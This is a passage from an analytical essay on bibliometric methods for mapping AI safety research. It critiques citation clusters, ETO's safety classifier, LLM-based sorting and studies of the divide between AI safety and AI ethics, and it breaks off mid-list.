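Some of the 15,197 papers were not about safety. Multiplying the size of each cluster by its estimated share of relevant papers gives a total of about 12,400 relevant papers using the appendix's percentages, or 12,700 using the main text's. Sampling error alone could shift the total by roughly 650 in either direction, so the gap between the two estimates matters little here.

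The table below uses the appendix's percentages and a total of 1.9 million AI papers.

| Rule | Papers in the clusters | Weighted by relevance | Unweighted share of AI papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 40% relevant, as published | 15,197 | 12,400 | 0.80% |
| At least 25% relevant | 16,061 | 12,600 | 0.85% |
| All 13 shortlisted clusters | 17,972 | 12,900 | 0.95% |
| At least 60% relevant | 13,410 | 11,400 | 0.71% |
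| At least 70% relevant | 11,158 | 9,800 | 0.59% |
| As published, plus the appendix cluster | 16,465 | 12,900 | 0.87% |

The exact cut-off of 40 percent mattered little. The clusters that passed were all at least 56 percent relevant, and those that failed were at most 28 percent relevant, so any cut-off between those figures would have selected the same eight. Including all 13 clusters would have added 2,775 papers, of which only about 530 were relevant.

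A stricter cut-off of 70 percent would have changed the topics much more, removing all three reward learning clusters and leaving only robustness and interpretability. With the main text's figures, one reward learning cluster of 1,352 papers would remain, so the inconsistency between the tables could determine whether reward learning appeared as a topic.

Including the appendix cluster in the main results would have added about 520 relevant papers, increasing the estimated size of the field by only 4 percent. But the cluster contains the field's best-known works on catastrophic risk.

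Toner and Acharya made a borderline decision to count imitation learning as relevant. Most of the work in the cluster of 2,252 papers on robots was imitation learning. If they had classed it as irrelevant, the cluster's relevance would have fallen below 50 percent and perhaps below the cut-off. Excluding the cluster would have removed more papers than including the appendix cluster would have added.

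### Later versions of the map

CSET's August 2021 update dissolved all the original clusters before the study appeared. Toner and Acharya listed the most similar new cluster for each old one, but CSET has since rebuilt the map more than once. CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) had over 85,000 clusters, compared with about 127,000 in the version Rahkovsky and colleagues described. Because the old clusters no longer exist, someone who wanted to know how the eight had grown would need the original list of papers or would have to repeat the whole selection.

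Since December 2025, ETO has grouped articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citation links. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that the old clusters sometimes combined articles on wildly different subjects because one cited another. A language model calculates the similarity, so two articles need not use the same words to count as similar. The new clusters should be more coherent, but two papers on the same problem may be less likely to end up together if their abstracts describe it very differently.

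The current map also forms its clusters mainly from older articles. To make the clusters stable, ETO first sets aside any article less than 1,000 days old and many older ones with few citation links. It then adds each of these articles to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. Fewer than 1 percent of articles now switch clusters when ETO runs the algorithm again.

This stability has a drawback for AI safety. For an update in December 2025, the rule excludes almost everything published since early 2023 when forming the clusters. In the count of papers at three machine learning conferences, 84 percent of the safety papers up to 2025 came from 2024 or 2025. Most of these would not have shaped the clusters, so a new topic such as AI control might appear only as an addition to an older one. ETO warns that people cannot use the clusters to track research historically.

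Before this change, Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco had used the map to look for research on trustworthy AI. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes how they took keywords from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and kept clusters in which at least 25 percent of the articles matched. Eighteen clusters qualified, with 29,858 articles from the previous five years. ETO noted that its classifier had found a similar number of AI safety articles, about 30,000, but cautioned that the two definitions only partly overlapped.

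The similar totals could easily be a coincidence. The 29,858 articles include every recent article in the eighteen clusters. If only a quarter of them matched the search, as the rule allows, that would be about 7,500 articles. Privacy protection was also one of the most common subjects in these clusters, but ETO's definition of AI safety excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning.

Recent maps devoted to AI safety tend to use links other than citations. The four clusters in *AI Safety for Everyone* come from words that appear together in titles and abstracts, so they show which terms researchers combine but not which papers they build on. The doctoral students' map of 200 papers, *What holds AI safety together*, links people and institutions by co-authorship. One reader suggested that a citation analysis would complement it. It could also help test the students' selection, since any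 work that many of the 200 papers cite but the list omits would be a good candidate for inclusion.

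## Sorting papers with classifiers and comparing the methods

Researchers who select papers by citation cluster include or exclude each cluster as a whole, so they miss safety papers in clusters that are mostly about other topics. A classifier labels each paper separately, usually from the title and abstract. ETO used a classifier to estimate that about 2 percent of AI research concerns safety, so the estimate depends on how accurately that classifier labelled papers.

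### How ETO made its classifier

People often train a classifier on papers they have labelled by hand. ETO staff had labelled 2,806 papers, too few for such a varied subject, so they used weak supervision to label more. In weak supervision, people write rough rules for guessing a paper's label, and software combines the guesses to label papers that nobody has read. The documentation for ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* gives the steps.

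1. Staff added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers to the 2,806 labelled ones. They set aside 15 percent of the total for developing rules and 15 percent for testing, and kept 70 percent for training.
2. They developed 83 rules. Of these, 69 matched keywords, text patterns or dates in a paper's title, abstract, venue or year of publication. The other 14 used groups of papers with similar wording.
3. A platform called Snorkel Flow combined the rules' guesses into a "weak" label for each paper.
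4. ETO trained a logistic regression model on the weak labels. Logistic regression gives each feature of a paper a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

One rule might label a paper "safety" if its abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might label papers on crime prediction "not safety". These examples are invented because ETO's documentation gives the number of rules but doesn't list them. On average, about five rules labeled each paper, and their labels conflicted on about a tenth of the papers. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74 percent on the development papers, according to its *How we define AI safety*.

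The trained model can accept relevant papers that the rules miss. If papers that mention adversarial examples also tend to mention "perturbations", the model can learn to accept a paper that has only the word "perturbations". But it also learns the rules' mistakes. Since most of the rules match words or patterns, the model probably shares some of the weaknesses of a keyword search, such as accepting a statistics paper because it contains the word "robust".

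ETO treated the year of publication as one clue to whether a paper was about safety, and rules that use dates could also affect its growth figures. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety research grew 312 percent between 2018 and 2023. If a rule was more likely to label recent papers as safety research, it could have produced some of that growth. ETO does not say how many rules used dates, or whether the final model took the year into account.

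The classifier may also miss more papers from 2024 than from 2020, because much of the research on jailbreaking and red-teaming chatbots came out after ETO described the classifier in June 2023. ETO's log of major changes lists later updates to data sources and other models, but no retraining of it.

### Correcting ETO's count

On the hand-labelled test papers, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent. ETO then ran it on every English-language AI article in its database and found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO's first release on the subject had found about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022. Both times, ETO reported that safety articles made up about 2 percent of AI articles.

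The test scores can be used to correct the count. If 73.1 percent of the 45,000 articles are really about safety, the classifier found about 32,900 relevant articles and wrongly included 12,100. If those 32,900 are 79.8 percent of all the relevant articles, the true total is:

45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,200

On these figures, the classifier wrongly included about 12,100 articles and missed about 8,300 relevant ones. Because these errors partly cancel out, the count is only about 9 percent too high, even though more than a quarter of the articles in it are irrelevant.

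The correction is also uncertain because the test set was small. If the labelled papers were spread evenly, the test set had about 420 papers, about 130 of them relevant. Sampling error alone could put the corrected total anywhere from about 37,000 to 46,000.

The 2 percent figure is now out of date because ETO has moved its window to 2019–2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The new tables give no total for safety, but it can be estimated from the country figures. ETO's AI safety table lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21 percent of safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. For AI research as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25 percent, which implies a total of about 1.84 million. Safety's share is then about 3 percent.

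The rise from 2 to 3 percent may be smaller than it looks. "About 2 percent" could be rounded down from nearly 2.5, and ETO updated its data sources in October 2025, so the two figures come from different versions of the database.

### Why precision falls when a topic is rare

The correction to 41,200 assumes that the classifier did as well on the whole database as on the test papers. But the test papers were not a random sample of AI research, because ETO drew its labelled papers partly from conferences, workshops and repositories relevant to safety. By the earlier estimate, about 31 percent of the test papers were relevant to safety, compared with ETO's figure of 2 percent for AI research as a whole.

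This difference can greatly reduce precision. Suppose a database holds 100,000 AI papers, of which 2,000 are about safety, and a classifier finds 80 percent of those, or 1,600. If it also wrongly accepts 1 percent of the other 98,000, it adds 980 irrelevant papers, and its precision is 1,600 out of 2,580, or 62 percent. If it wrongly accepts 2 percent, it adds 1,960, and precision falls to 45 percent. Even a low false-positive rate greatly reduces precision because there are so many irrelevant papers.

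The table shows the same calculation for a test set like ETO's and for a database in which safety papers are rare. Recall is 80 percent throughout.

| Irrelevant papers wrongly accepted | Precision if 31% of papers are relevant | Precision if 2% are relevant |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 99% | 77% |
| 1% | 97% | 62% |
| 2% | 95% | 45% |
| 13% | 73% | 11% |

ETO's test results match the bottom row, so the classifier wrongly accepted about 13 percent of the irrelevant test papers. It can't have had the same error rate across the whole database, or it would have labelled about 14 percent of all AI papers as safety research. Most AI papers must be easier to reject than the ones in the test. That makes sense because a safety workshop paper that narrowly fails ETO's definition looks much more like safety research than a paper on recognising crop diseases does.

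If the classifier accepted 2 percent of all AI papers, it cannot have wrongly accepted much more than 2 percent of the irrelevant ones. But the estimated size of the field still depends heavily on the exact share of irrelevant papers it accepted. The next table assumes that ETO's 45,000 articles are exactly 2 percent of AI research and that recall is 80 percent.

| Irrelevant papers wrongly accepted | Precision | True number of safety articles |
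|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 90% | 50,800 |
| 0.5% | 75% | 42,500 |
| 1% | 51% | 28,500 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 14,300 |

ETO's test cannot show which row is closest, because the test papers were unusually hard to sort. ETO warns that the model sometimes produces false positives. Reading a random sample of 400 of the 45,000 articles would measure precision to within about five percentage points.

### Four ways of finding AI research

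One way to judge a classifier that makes errors like these is to check whether other methods find the same papers. CSET did this for AI research as a whole in *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), which applied four methods to about 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards.

- The keyword search used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms.
- The field labels came from a model that compared each paper's text with Wikipedia articles about academic fields. A paper counted if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three closest subfields.
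- The classifier had learned from arXiv's subject categories, which authors choose and volunteer editors check.
- The cluster method took every paper in a citation cluster if most of the cluster's papers appeared to be about AI.

Between them, the four methods picked out 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000, or 12 percent. Nearly half the 5 million came from a single method.

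Schoeberl and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of papers whose subject was already known. One held about 88,000 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and the other came from arXiv.

| Method | Papers found | Share with Chinese authors | Recall on conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
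| Field labels | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| Classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for papers in English, but it had an advantage in both tests. It was trained on arXiv's labels and then tested on arXiv papers, and its training data included many of the conference papers. Some of its misses among the conference papers are easy to defend, such as a study of the online drug market Silk Road that appeared at a conference on the World Wide Web.

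The keyword search missed half the papers from the leading AI conferences, even though CSET had developed its search terms over two years.

The field labels and the classifier found almost the same number of papers, 2.72 and 2.71 million, but only 56 percent of each set appeared in the other. Comparing only the totals would greatly overstate how well the two methods agree.

The choice of method also changed China's share by nine percentage points, while the American share stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Language probably explains part of the change in China's share. The keyword search included Chinese terms, and 26 percent of its results had a title or abstract in Chinese, compared with 16 percent for the clusters.

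These results affect ETO's safety count too, because ETO counts a paper as safety research only if a separate classifier has already labelled it as AI. If that classifier identifies 87 percent of safety papers as AI, as it did with AI papers on arXiv, the combined recall is 0.87 × 0.798, or about 69 percent. The corrected total would then be about 47,400 instead of 41,200. The classifier could miss a larger share of safety papers that read more like law or philosophy than computer science.

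### Comparisons on AI safety and on another policy topic

Schoeberl and colleagues studied AI research in general, and no one appears to have run the same four-way test on AI safety. Such a test might well show less agreement, because arXiv has categories for AI that a classifier can learn from but none for AI safety.

The nearest thing to a comparison of the methods is an appendix in which Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers by title, venue and year, then compared their own labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*. They agreed with 81 percent of the earlier study's ethics labels but only 27 percent of its safety labels. Agreement also varied by venue. They kept 97 percent of the matched papers from the leading conference on fairness and accountability as either safety or ethics, but only 37 percent of those from NeurIPS.

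Silva and Oduro put reliability and explanation in a class separate from safety, and suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition combine the two. Doing so raises the agreement on safety papers from 27 to 58 percent. They classed a further 32 percent as general machine learning, and the broader definition would still exclude these. They say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. If they are right, *Mind the Gap!* made many errors that don't depend on where one draws the boundary.

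The comparison covers only papers that *Mind the Gap!* had kept. It shows how many of those papers Silva and Oduro rejected, but not how many of the papers they counted as safety research were missing from *Mind the Gap!*.

Two teams can disagree even when they start from the same official text. The United Nations has 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty, with 169 targets. In *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki compared their own keyword queries for six of the goals with those of the publisher Elsevier. Both teams had worked from the UN's targets, and Armitage and colleagues ran both sets of queries on the same database for the same years, so differences in coverage cannot explain the disagreement.

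For every goal, fewer than 25 percent of the papers that either query found appeared in both sets. Armitage and colleagues then loosened their queries by dropping most "action" terms, such as "reduce". The overlap for the health goal rose to 56 percent, but each team still had more than 400,000 health papers that the other lacked. Country rankings changed for all six goals, and nine countries moved in the ranking for ocean research.

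Much of the disagreement was about relevance. Elsevier's query counted any paper that used the word "marine" as research on the ocean goal. Armitage and colleagues thought this was far too broad, because the goal is to conserve the ocean and use it sustainably, and a study of marine viruses may have nothing to do with that. Other differences were unintended results of wording. Elsevier searched for fixed phrases such as "poverty reduction", so it could miss a paper about "ending poverty".

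Armitage and colleagues also checked 30 papers from each of their own queries and judged 80 to 97 percent of them clearly relevant. A query can therefore return mostly relevant papers by its creators' standards and still differ greatly from another query in which papers it finds.

Leiden Madtrics' *Consensus and dissensus in ‘mappings’ of science for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)* suggests that such disagreement should not be surprising, because the goals describe policy aims and have no direct relation to fields of science. AI safety has a similar problem, since many of its definitions also describe a purpose.

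### Language models as sorters

A language model can sort papers using only written instructions, without the labelled papers or rules that classifiers like ETO's need, so a mapper can put a definition into the prompt and start sorting the same day. In 2024 CSET used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on two other subjects. One prompt had the model summarise each paper in a sentence, and another had it sort the summaries. Precision was 88 percent and recall 100 percent for research on developing large language models. Precision was about the same for chip design and fabrication, but recall was only 73 percent, so good results on one subject don't guarantee good results on another.

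Small changes to a prompt can change the labels. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into policy topics. They varied three parts of the prompt:

- descriptions of the topics
- notes on tricky cases
- a few examples for each topic

They tried every combination and gave the models between one and 1,000 titles at a time. They ran a separate experiment on whether survey answers expressed emotion.

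Adding a little context to the most basic prompt helped most. Further additions usually helped a little, but some made the labels less accurate. The best prompt depended on the model, the task and the number of texts per request. Most researchers give the models one title at a time, which was not the most accurate choice in more than half the combinations. On the survey answers, the same prompt could produce different labels on different runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

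Abortion was one of the tricky cases. The official codebook puts abortion bills under civil rights, but the models often put them under health until a note was added to correct this. The same could happen with ETO's definition, which leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Without a note on the subject, a model might include that research because many people would consider it safety research.

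Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. But researchers still have to decide the tricky cases, even with a better model. Gunes and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate each labelling task separately. They also describe work by Reich and colleagues (2025), who tried more than 1,500 prompts in over two million requests to a model and recommended a majority vote among several models.

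Prompts also need a rule for unclear cases. ETO's human annotators had to answer no, whereas Silva and Oduro first told the model to choose safety or ethics so that they would lose fewer relevant papers. In the next round, they used a longer prompt to remove papers that mentioned safety only in passing. This cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182, so stopping after the first round would have made their count 45 percent higher.

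*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) made a larger cut. It used a two-stage process to pick out papers on "AI safety & reliability" from a collection on generative AI, which removed about two-thirds of the collection and left 1,178 papers.

Silva and Oduro also ran a second model, Gemma 4, on samples of their papers. In the first round, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98 percent of papers, and kappa was 0.89. One of the two researchers then labelled the cases where the models disagreed, and sided with the main model in only 12 of 30 such cases from the first round. In the other 18, the main model had kept a paper it should have dropped, as expected from the instruction to keep doubtful papers.

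This check has two gaps. Nobody reviewed the papers the models agreed on, so an error both models made would have gone unnoticed. Both models also followed the same prompts, so their agreement does not show how much the wording mattered. Silva and Oduro could test the effect of wording by rewriting the prompts in several ways and running each version on the same few hundred papers.

### The checks a map should report

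A map should come with a labelled sample that represents the papers it sorted. Recall is the harder measure to check, and checking it takes more planning when a topic is rare. By the earlier figures, ETO's classifier missed about 8,300 articles among the roughly 2.2 million it rejected. A random sample of 500 rejected articles would contain, on average, only about two of the missed ones, far too few for a reliable estimate. It's better to sample heavily where missed papers are likely, such as among rejected papers that contain a safety keyword, and then weight the results to match the whole database. The mapper should also publish the labelled sample so that people with a different definition can relabel it.

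Elsevier found a less laborious way to estimate the recall of its search queries for research on the Sustainable Development Goals. Kashnitsky, Roberge and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals*, chose specialist journals for each goal and checked how many of their papers the queries found. They required the queries to find at least 60 percent. If recall looked low, they read about 50 of the missed papers to see how many were relevant. For a map of AI safety research, this method could overestimate recall, because papers in specialist venues are the most likely to use the field's usual vocabulary.

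Elsevier's experience also shows how much a count can depend on recall. Its 2021 method found twice as many articles on average as the 2020 version, with precision still above 80 percent. If the old version found 100 papers, the new one found 200, at least 160 of them relevant, so the old version's recall was at most about 63 percent of the relevant papers the new one found.

The mapper should also run a second method on the same database and report how many papers the two sets share. Comparing totals is not enough, because two methods can find similar numbers of papers but different papers, as the field labels and the classifier did for AI research. The mapper should read the papers that only one method found to see what the other missed. If the two methods share a definition, a prompt or a keyword filter, the mapper should say so, since they may then make the same mistakes.

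Many classifiers give each paper a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off for including it. Results at several cut-offs show how much depends on that choice. Elsevier accepted a paper from its machine learning model only at 95 percent or more, which added about 3.5 percent to what the queries had found. A lower cut-off would have added more papers and probably more mistakes. Silva and Oduro give the counts from both of their rounds, and the growth curves have the same shape in each, which makes their finding of rapid growth more convincing than either count would alone.

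Finally, other people need access to the papers and labels. ETO cannot release its full database because some of the data belongs to commercial providers, but it publishes its labels for every work in OpenAlex, a free database, in the *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*. The labels only mark each work as about AI safety or not, without a probability, so nobody can use them to test a different threshold. ETO updates them every month, so a study should record the version it used. Anyone can still draw 400 works that the classifier marked as AI safety, read the abstracts, and measure its precision outside the test set.

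## Measuring the divide between AI safety and AI ethics

ETO counts research on unwanted bias as AI safety, whereas Silva and Oduro put it in a separate ethics class. Two other pairs of researchers have tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. They first had to assign each paper to one field or the other, and how they did so explains much of what they found.

### Does ethics belong inside safety?

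People can count AI ethics as part of AI safety, keep the two apart, or put both under a broader term. *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, lists HELM Safety among new benchmarks for responsible AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for both fields.

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* describes two arguments that keep the communities apart. Many ethics researchers object that a focus on unlikely but extreme dangers takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Some engineers complain that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems, and that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" don't specify how to change a model or its training.

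The charge of distraction is about resources, so the best evidence would be budgets and hiring records, which neither study collected. Merging safety and ethics into one category would make the charge harder to check. If a funder spends $9 million on jailbreaks and $1 million on discrimination, someone using ETO's definition would report $10 million for safety, which hides the disputed split.

The complaint about vagueness applies to some ethics research much more than to the rest. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh annotated papers from both fields, they recorded work on fairness metrics 370 times and on fairness trade-offs 257 times, and much of this work is mathematics that an engineer can use.

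The argument for merging the fields is that they share problems. Ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to understand opaque models. Accountability and scalable oversight both concern how people can reliably supervise AI. Roytburg and Miller conclude that a truly safe system must be just, and that a just system must be robust and controllable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious, because forcing the fields together might weaken the independent lines of inquiry that separate communities can follow.

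A mapper doesn't have to settle the dispute, and can label fairness research separately and give totals with and without it.

### How keywords put papers on one side

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Four venues cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover language processing. The other three are the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out preprints, partly because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice.

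The study kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then screened each title and abstract and removed papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's label came from its keywords:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

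A paper with a score of 1 is "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Authors were scored the same way, using all their papers in the corpus combined.

The classification of many papers depends on word choice. "Interpretability", "explainability", "testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, while "transparency", "copyright" and "hate speech" are ethics keywords. Suppose two abstracts describe the same method of explaining loan decisions to applicants, but one calls it "interpretability" and the other calls it "transparency". If neither contains another keyword, the first paper counts as pure safety and the second as pure ethics. A study of gender bias that mentions "testing" counts as mixed. The phrase "AI transparency" is on the safety list, although "transparency"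 alone is on the ethics list.

The language model had also assigned each paper to safety or ethics, but the network analysis used the keyword scores. Comparing the two sets of labels would be an easy way to find out how often the keyword scores misclassified papers.

The researchers checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two annotators, with "111 examples" in brackets. Dividing 111 by 120 gives exactly 0.925, so the figure is the raw agreement, not kappa. The model kept a little over half the papers that reached it, which would put kappa at about 0.85, still very high. But the annotators were checking whether a paper should stay in the corpus, so their agreement doesn't show that the keywords correctly sorted it into safety or ethics.

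A separate test of the keywords, on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS, is harder to interpret. The safety keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords 80 percent of the ethics papers. Both figures may be too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false-positive rates, 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics, don't fit the final corpus. If unrelated NeurIPS papers had matched that often, more than 6,000 of the conference's 15,407 papers would have passed the keyword search, but only 1,970 did. If the false matches were mainly papers from the other field, far more than 9.5 percent of the corpus should be mixed. The test and the final search presumably used different text or matched it differently.

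When Silva and Oduro relabelled papers from the safety side, they classed many of them as general machine learning. Some of the distance in this study may therefore be between ethics researchers and machine learning researchers in general.

### What the figure of 83.1 percent measures

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-authorship links that join two authors from the same side. They left out everyone with only one paper in the corpus, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

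Overall homophily was 83.1 percent. Among links that involved a safety author, 73.5 percent led to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against each side's figure but only once in the total. The following numbers, scaled to 1,000 links between safety authors, reproduce all three percentages.

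| Link joins | Links |
|---|---:|
| Two safety authors | 1,000 |
| Two ethics authors | 773 |
| One of each | 361 |

Safety homophily is 1,000 out of 1,361, ethics homophily is 773 out of 1,134, and overall homophily is 1,773 out of 2,134. The study reports ten such sets of three percentages, for different versions of the network, and the same arithmetic reproduces every one to within 0.1 percentage points.

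This arithmetic allows only two groups, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 percent, were mixed. Leaving them out would make homophily 100 percent, because a pure safety author has written only papers with a score of 1 and a pure ethics author only papers with a score of 0, so the two can never have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller therefore almost certainly put each mixed author on one side, perhaps according to whether the author's score was above or below one half. They describe the 83.1 percent as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but it must include many people who have worked on both.

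The authors' labels also depend partly on the links. A co-written paper counts toward both people's scores and pushes them to the same side. Suppose everyone writes three papers, picks each topic by tossing a coin, and is assigned to the side where most of their papers fall. Two people who wrote exactly one paper together would be on the same side 62.5 percent of the time, even though nobody preferred partners from their own field.

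Roytburg and Miller tested their result against two kinds of artificial network. One kept the links but shuffled the labels among the authors, and the other rewired the links but kept each author's number of links. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either. But both procedures break the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so neither shows how much homophily that connection produces. A better test would shuffle the labels among the papers and then recompute the authors' labels.

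They also built a network of papers, linking two papers if they share an author. This avoids the problem, because each paper's label comes from its own text. Homophily was lower, at 71.2 percent. A rough calculation from the reported percentages suggests it would be about 52 percent if each paper had the same number of links but they formed regardless of field. So authors tend to stay on one side from one paper to the next. But only 46.5 percent of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper, which is hard to reconcile with the "deeply insular" structure that Roytburg and Miller describe.

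People tend to write about the same subject more than once, so almost any two topics would show some homophily. Repeating the measurements for interpretability and adversarial robustness, two topics within safety, would show whether the gap between safety and ethics is unusually wide.

### How fragile are the bridges?

A safety author and an ethics author who have never worked together may still share a co-author or be connected by a longer chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between the two groups and calculated what share of them passed through the authors with the most links.

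| Network | Top 1% of authors | Top 5% of authors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same links, shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Rewired links | 38.3% | 77.0% |

They took this as evidence that exchange between the fields depends on a small elite. The comparison with shuffled labels suggests a less dramatic explanation. A few authors have so many collaborators that they would connect almost any two groups, even groups chosen at random. The division between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points for the top 1 percent of authors and less than two for the top 5 percent. (The study's abstract attributes the bridging to 5 percent of papers, but these figures are for authors.)

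Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see how quickly the bridges disappeared. After they removed 100, the share of chains through the top 1 percent fell to zero, as it did in both artificial networks. One percent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 probably removed all of them.

The results for the top 5 percent don't support the claim that connections in the real network collapsed much faster. Removing 200 authors reduced the top 5 percent's share of the chains by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The real network did lose more at first, with the top 1 percent's share falling by 45 points after 50 removals, compared with 39 and 35 in the artificial networks.

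Another measure was the share of author pairs that a chain of a given length could connect.

| Pairs of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

An ethics author is more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. The ethics community seems loosely connected internally, perhaps because its members write in smaller teams. The corpus has about 3.4 pure safety authors per pure safety paper, but only 2.5 pure ethics authors per pure ethics paper.

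Roytburg and Miller compare the 16.9 percent with 21.5 percent, the figure they would expect if the labels were random. That benchmark seems too high. Shuffling labels within a fixed set of people does not change the overall share of connected pairs, which averages between 18 and 19 percent in the table if the two sides are roughly equal in size. The benchmark may be higher because the shuffled versions also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and probably more co-authors. In that case, part of the gap would come from a difference in who was included.

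Pairs from opposite sides were 1.4 percentage points less likely than the same-side average to connect within three steps, and 2.4 points less likely within five. Both differences were statistically significant. At seven steps the difference was one point, which could be due to chance. The evidence supports the idea that people prefer to work with others on their own side, but gives little support to the idea that the link between the fields is exceptionally fragile.

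### Conferences on one side, laboratories on the other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, revised October 2026) compares the content of AI safety and AI ethics research. Its ethics corpus contains all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT since 2018. Its 1,780 safety papers come from the pair's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

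They treated the two sides differently because the AIES and FAccT conferences are widely regarded as representative of AI ethics, while safety has no peer-reviewed conferences of its own. Safety researchers also publish much of their newest work outside peer-reviewed venues.

To find each side's distinctive vocabulary, they compared how often words appeared in the titles and abstracts of the two corpora. Words about racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to challenge a decision appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risk, technical bugs, backdoor attacks and errors on unfamiliar data were distinctive of the safety papers. Methods that involve the people affected by a system were almost absent from the safety papers.

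They also labelled each paper with up to three risks and up to three ways of reducing risk, using categories from both fields. Seven kinds of risk stood out as shared:

- lack of interpretability and explanation
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- lack of openness about data
- changes in the data a system receives
- malicious use

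Ethics and safety researchers often approach a shared risk differently. An ethics researcher may study whether an explanation helps a rejected applicant challenge a decision, while a safety researcher may look inside a model to predict or control its behaviour. Both study changing data, but ethics researchers usually ask whether a system stays fair, while safety researchers ask whether it keeps working. The most striking overlap was in methods for learning and modelling human values.

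One of the two researchers did all this labelling, and nobody checked it independently. That researcher's idea of what counts as "interpretability", for example, affected both the overlaps and the differences.

Their method of collecting papers probably created some of the contrast. Any paper at AIES counts as ethics, including one on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability and another on shaping the rewards of reinforcement learning agents. If these papers had come from one of the 35 laboratories, they could have counted as safety. The safety corpus probably includes *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 preprint that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote and that neither ethics conference published under that title.

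Collecting papers by laboratory or author can also bring in work that has little to do with safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied the inclusion rules from their earlier review but still list continual learning and self-supervised learning among methods found only in AI safety. Their randomly chosen examples are *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* and *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, whose titles suggest general machine learning. The safety risk they assigned most often, 282 times, was "suboptimal modeling choices", which almost any machine learning paper could address. They also list machine unlearning as a method found only in safety, but later discuss it as an interest of both fields.

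The difference in moral vocabulary is less likely to come from the sampling, because a preference for the word "injustice" over "backdoor" has no obvious connection with whether someone publishes at a conference or on a laboratory's website. The contrast in technical methods is much less reliable, because the safety sample includes so much machine learning and the ethics sample includes no general machine learning conference. Researchers could test this contrast by comparing fairness and safety papers from the same years of NeurIPS. Collecting ethics preprints from research institutes, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did for safety, would also help.

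### Silence and confrontation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also asked how papers in one field treat the other. They distinguish four modes:

- radical confrontation, in which a paper tries to discredit the other side
- disengagement, in which it does not seriously discuss the other side
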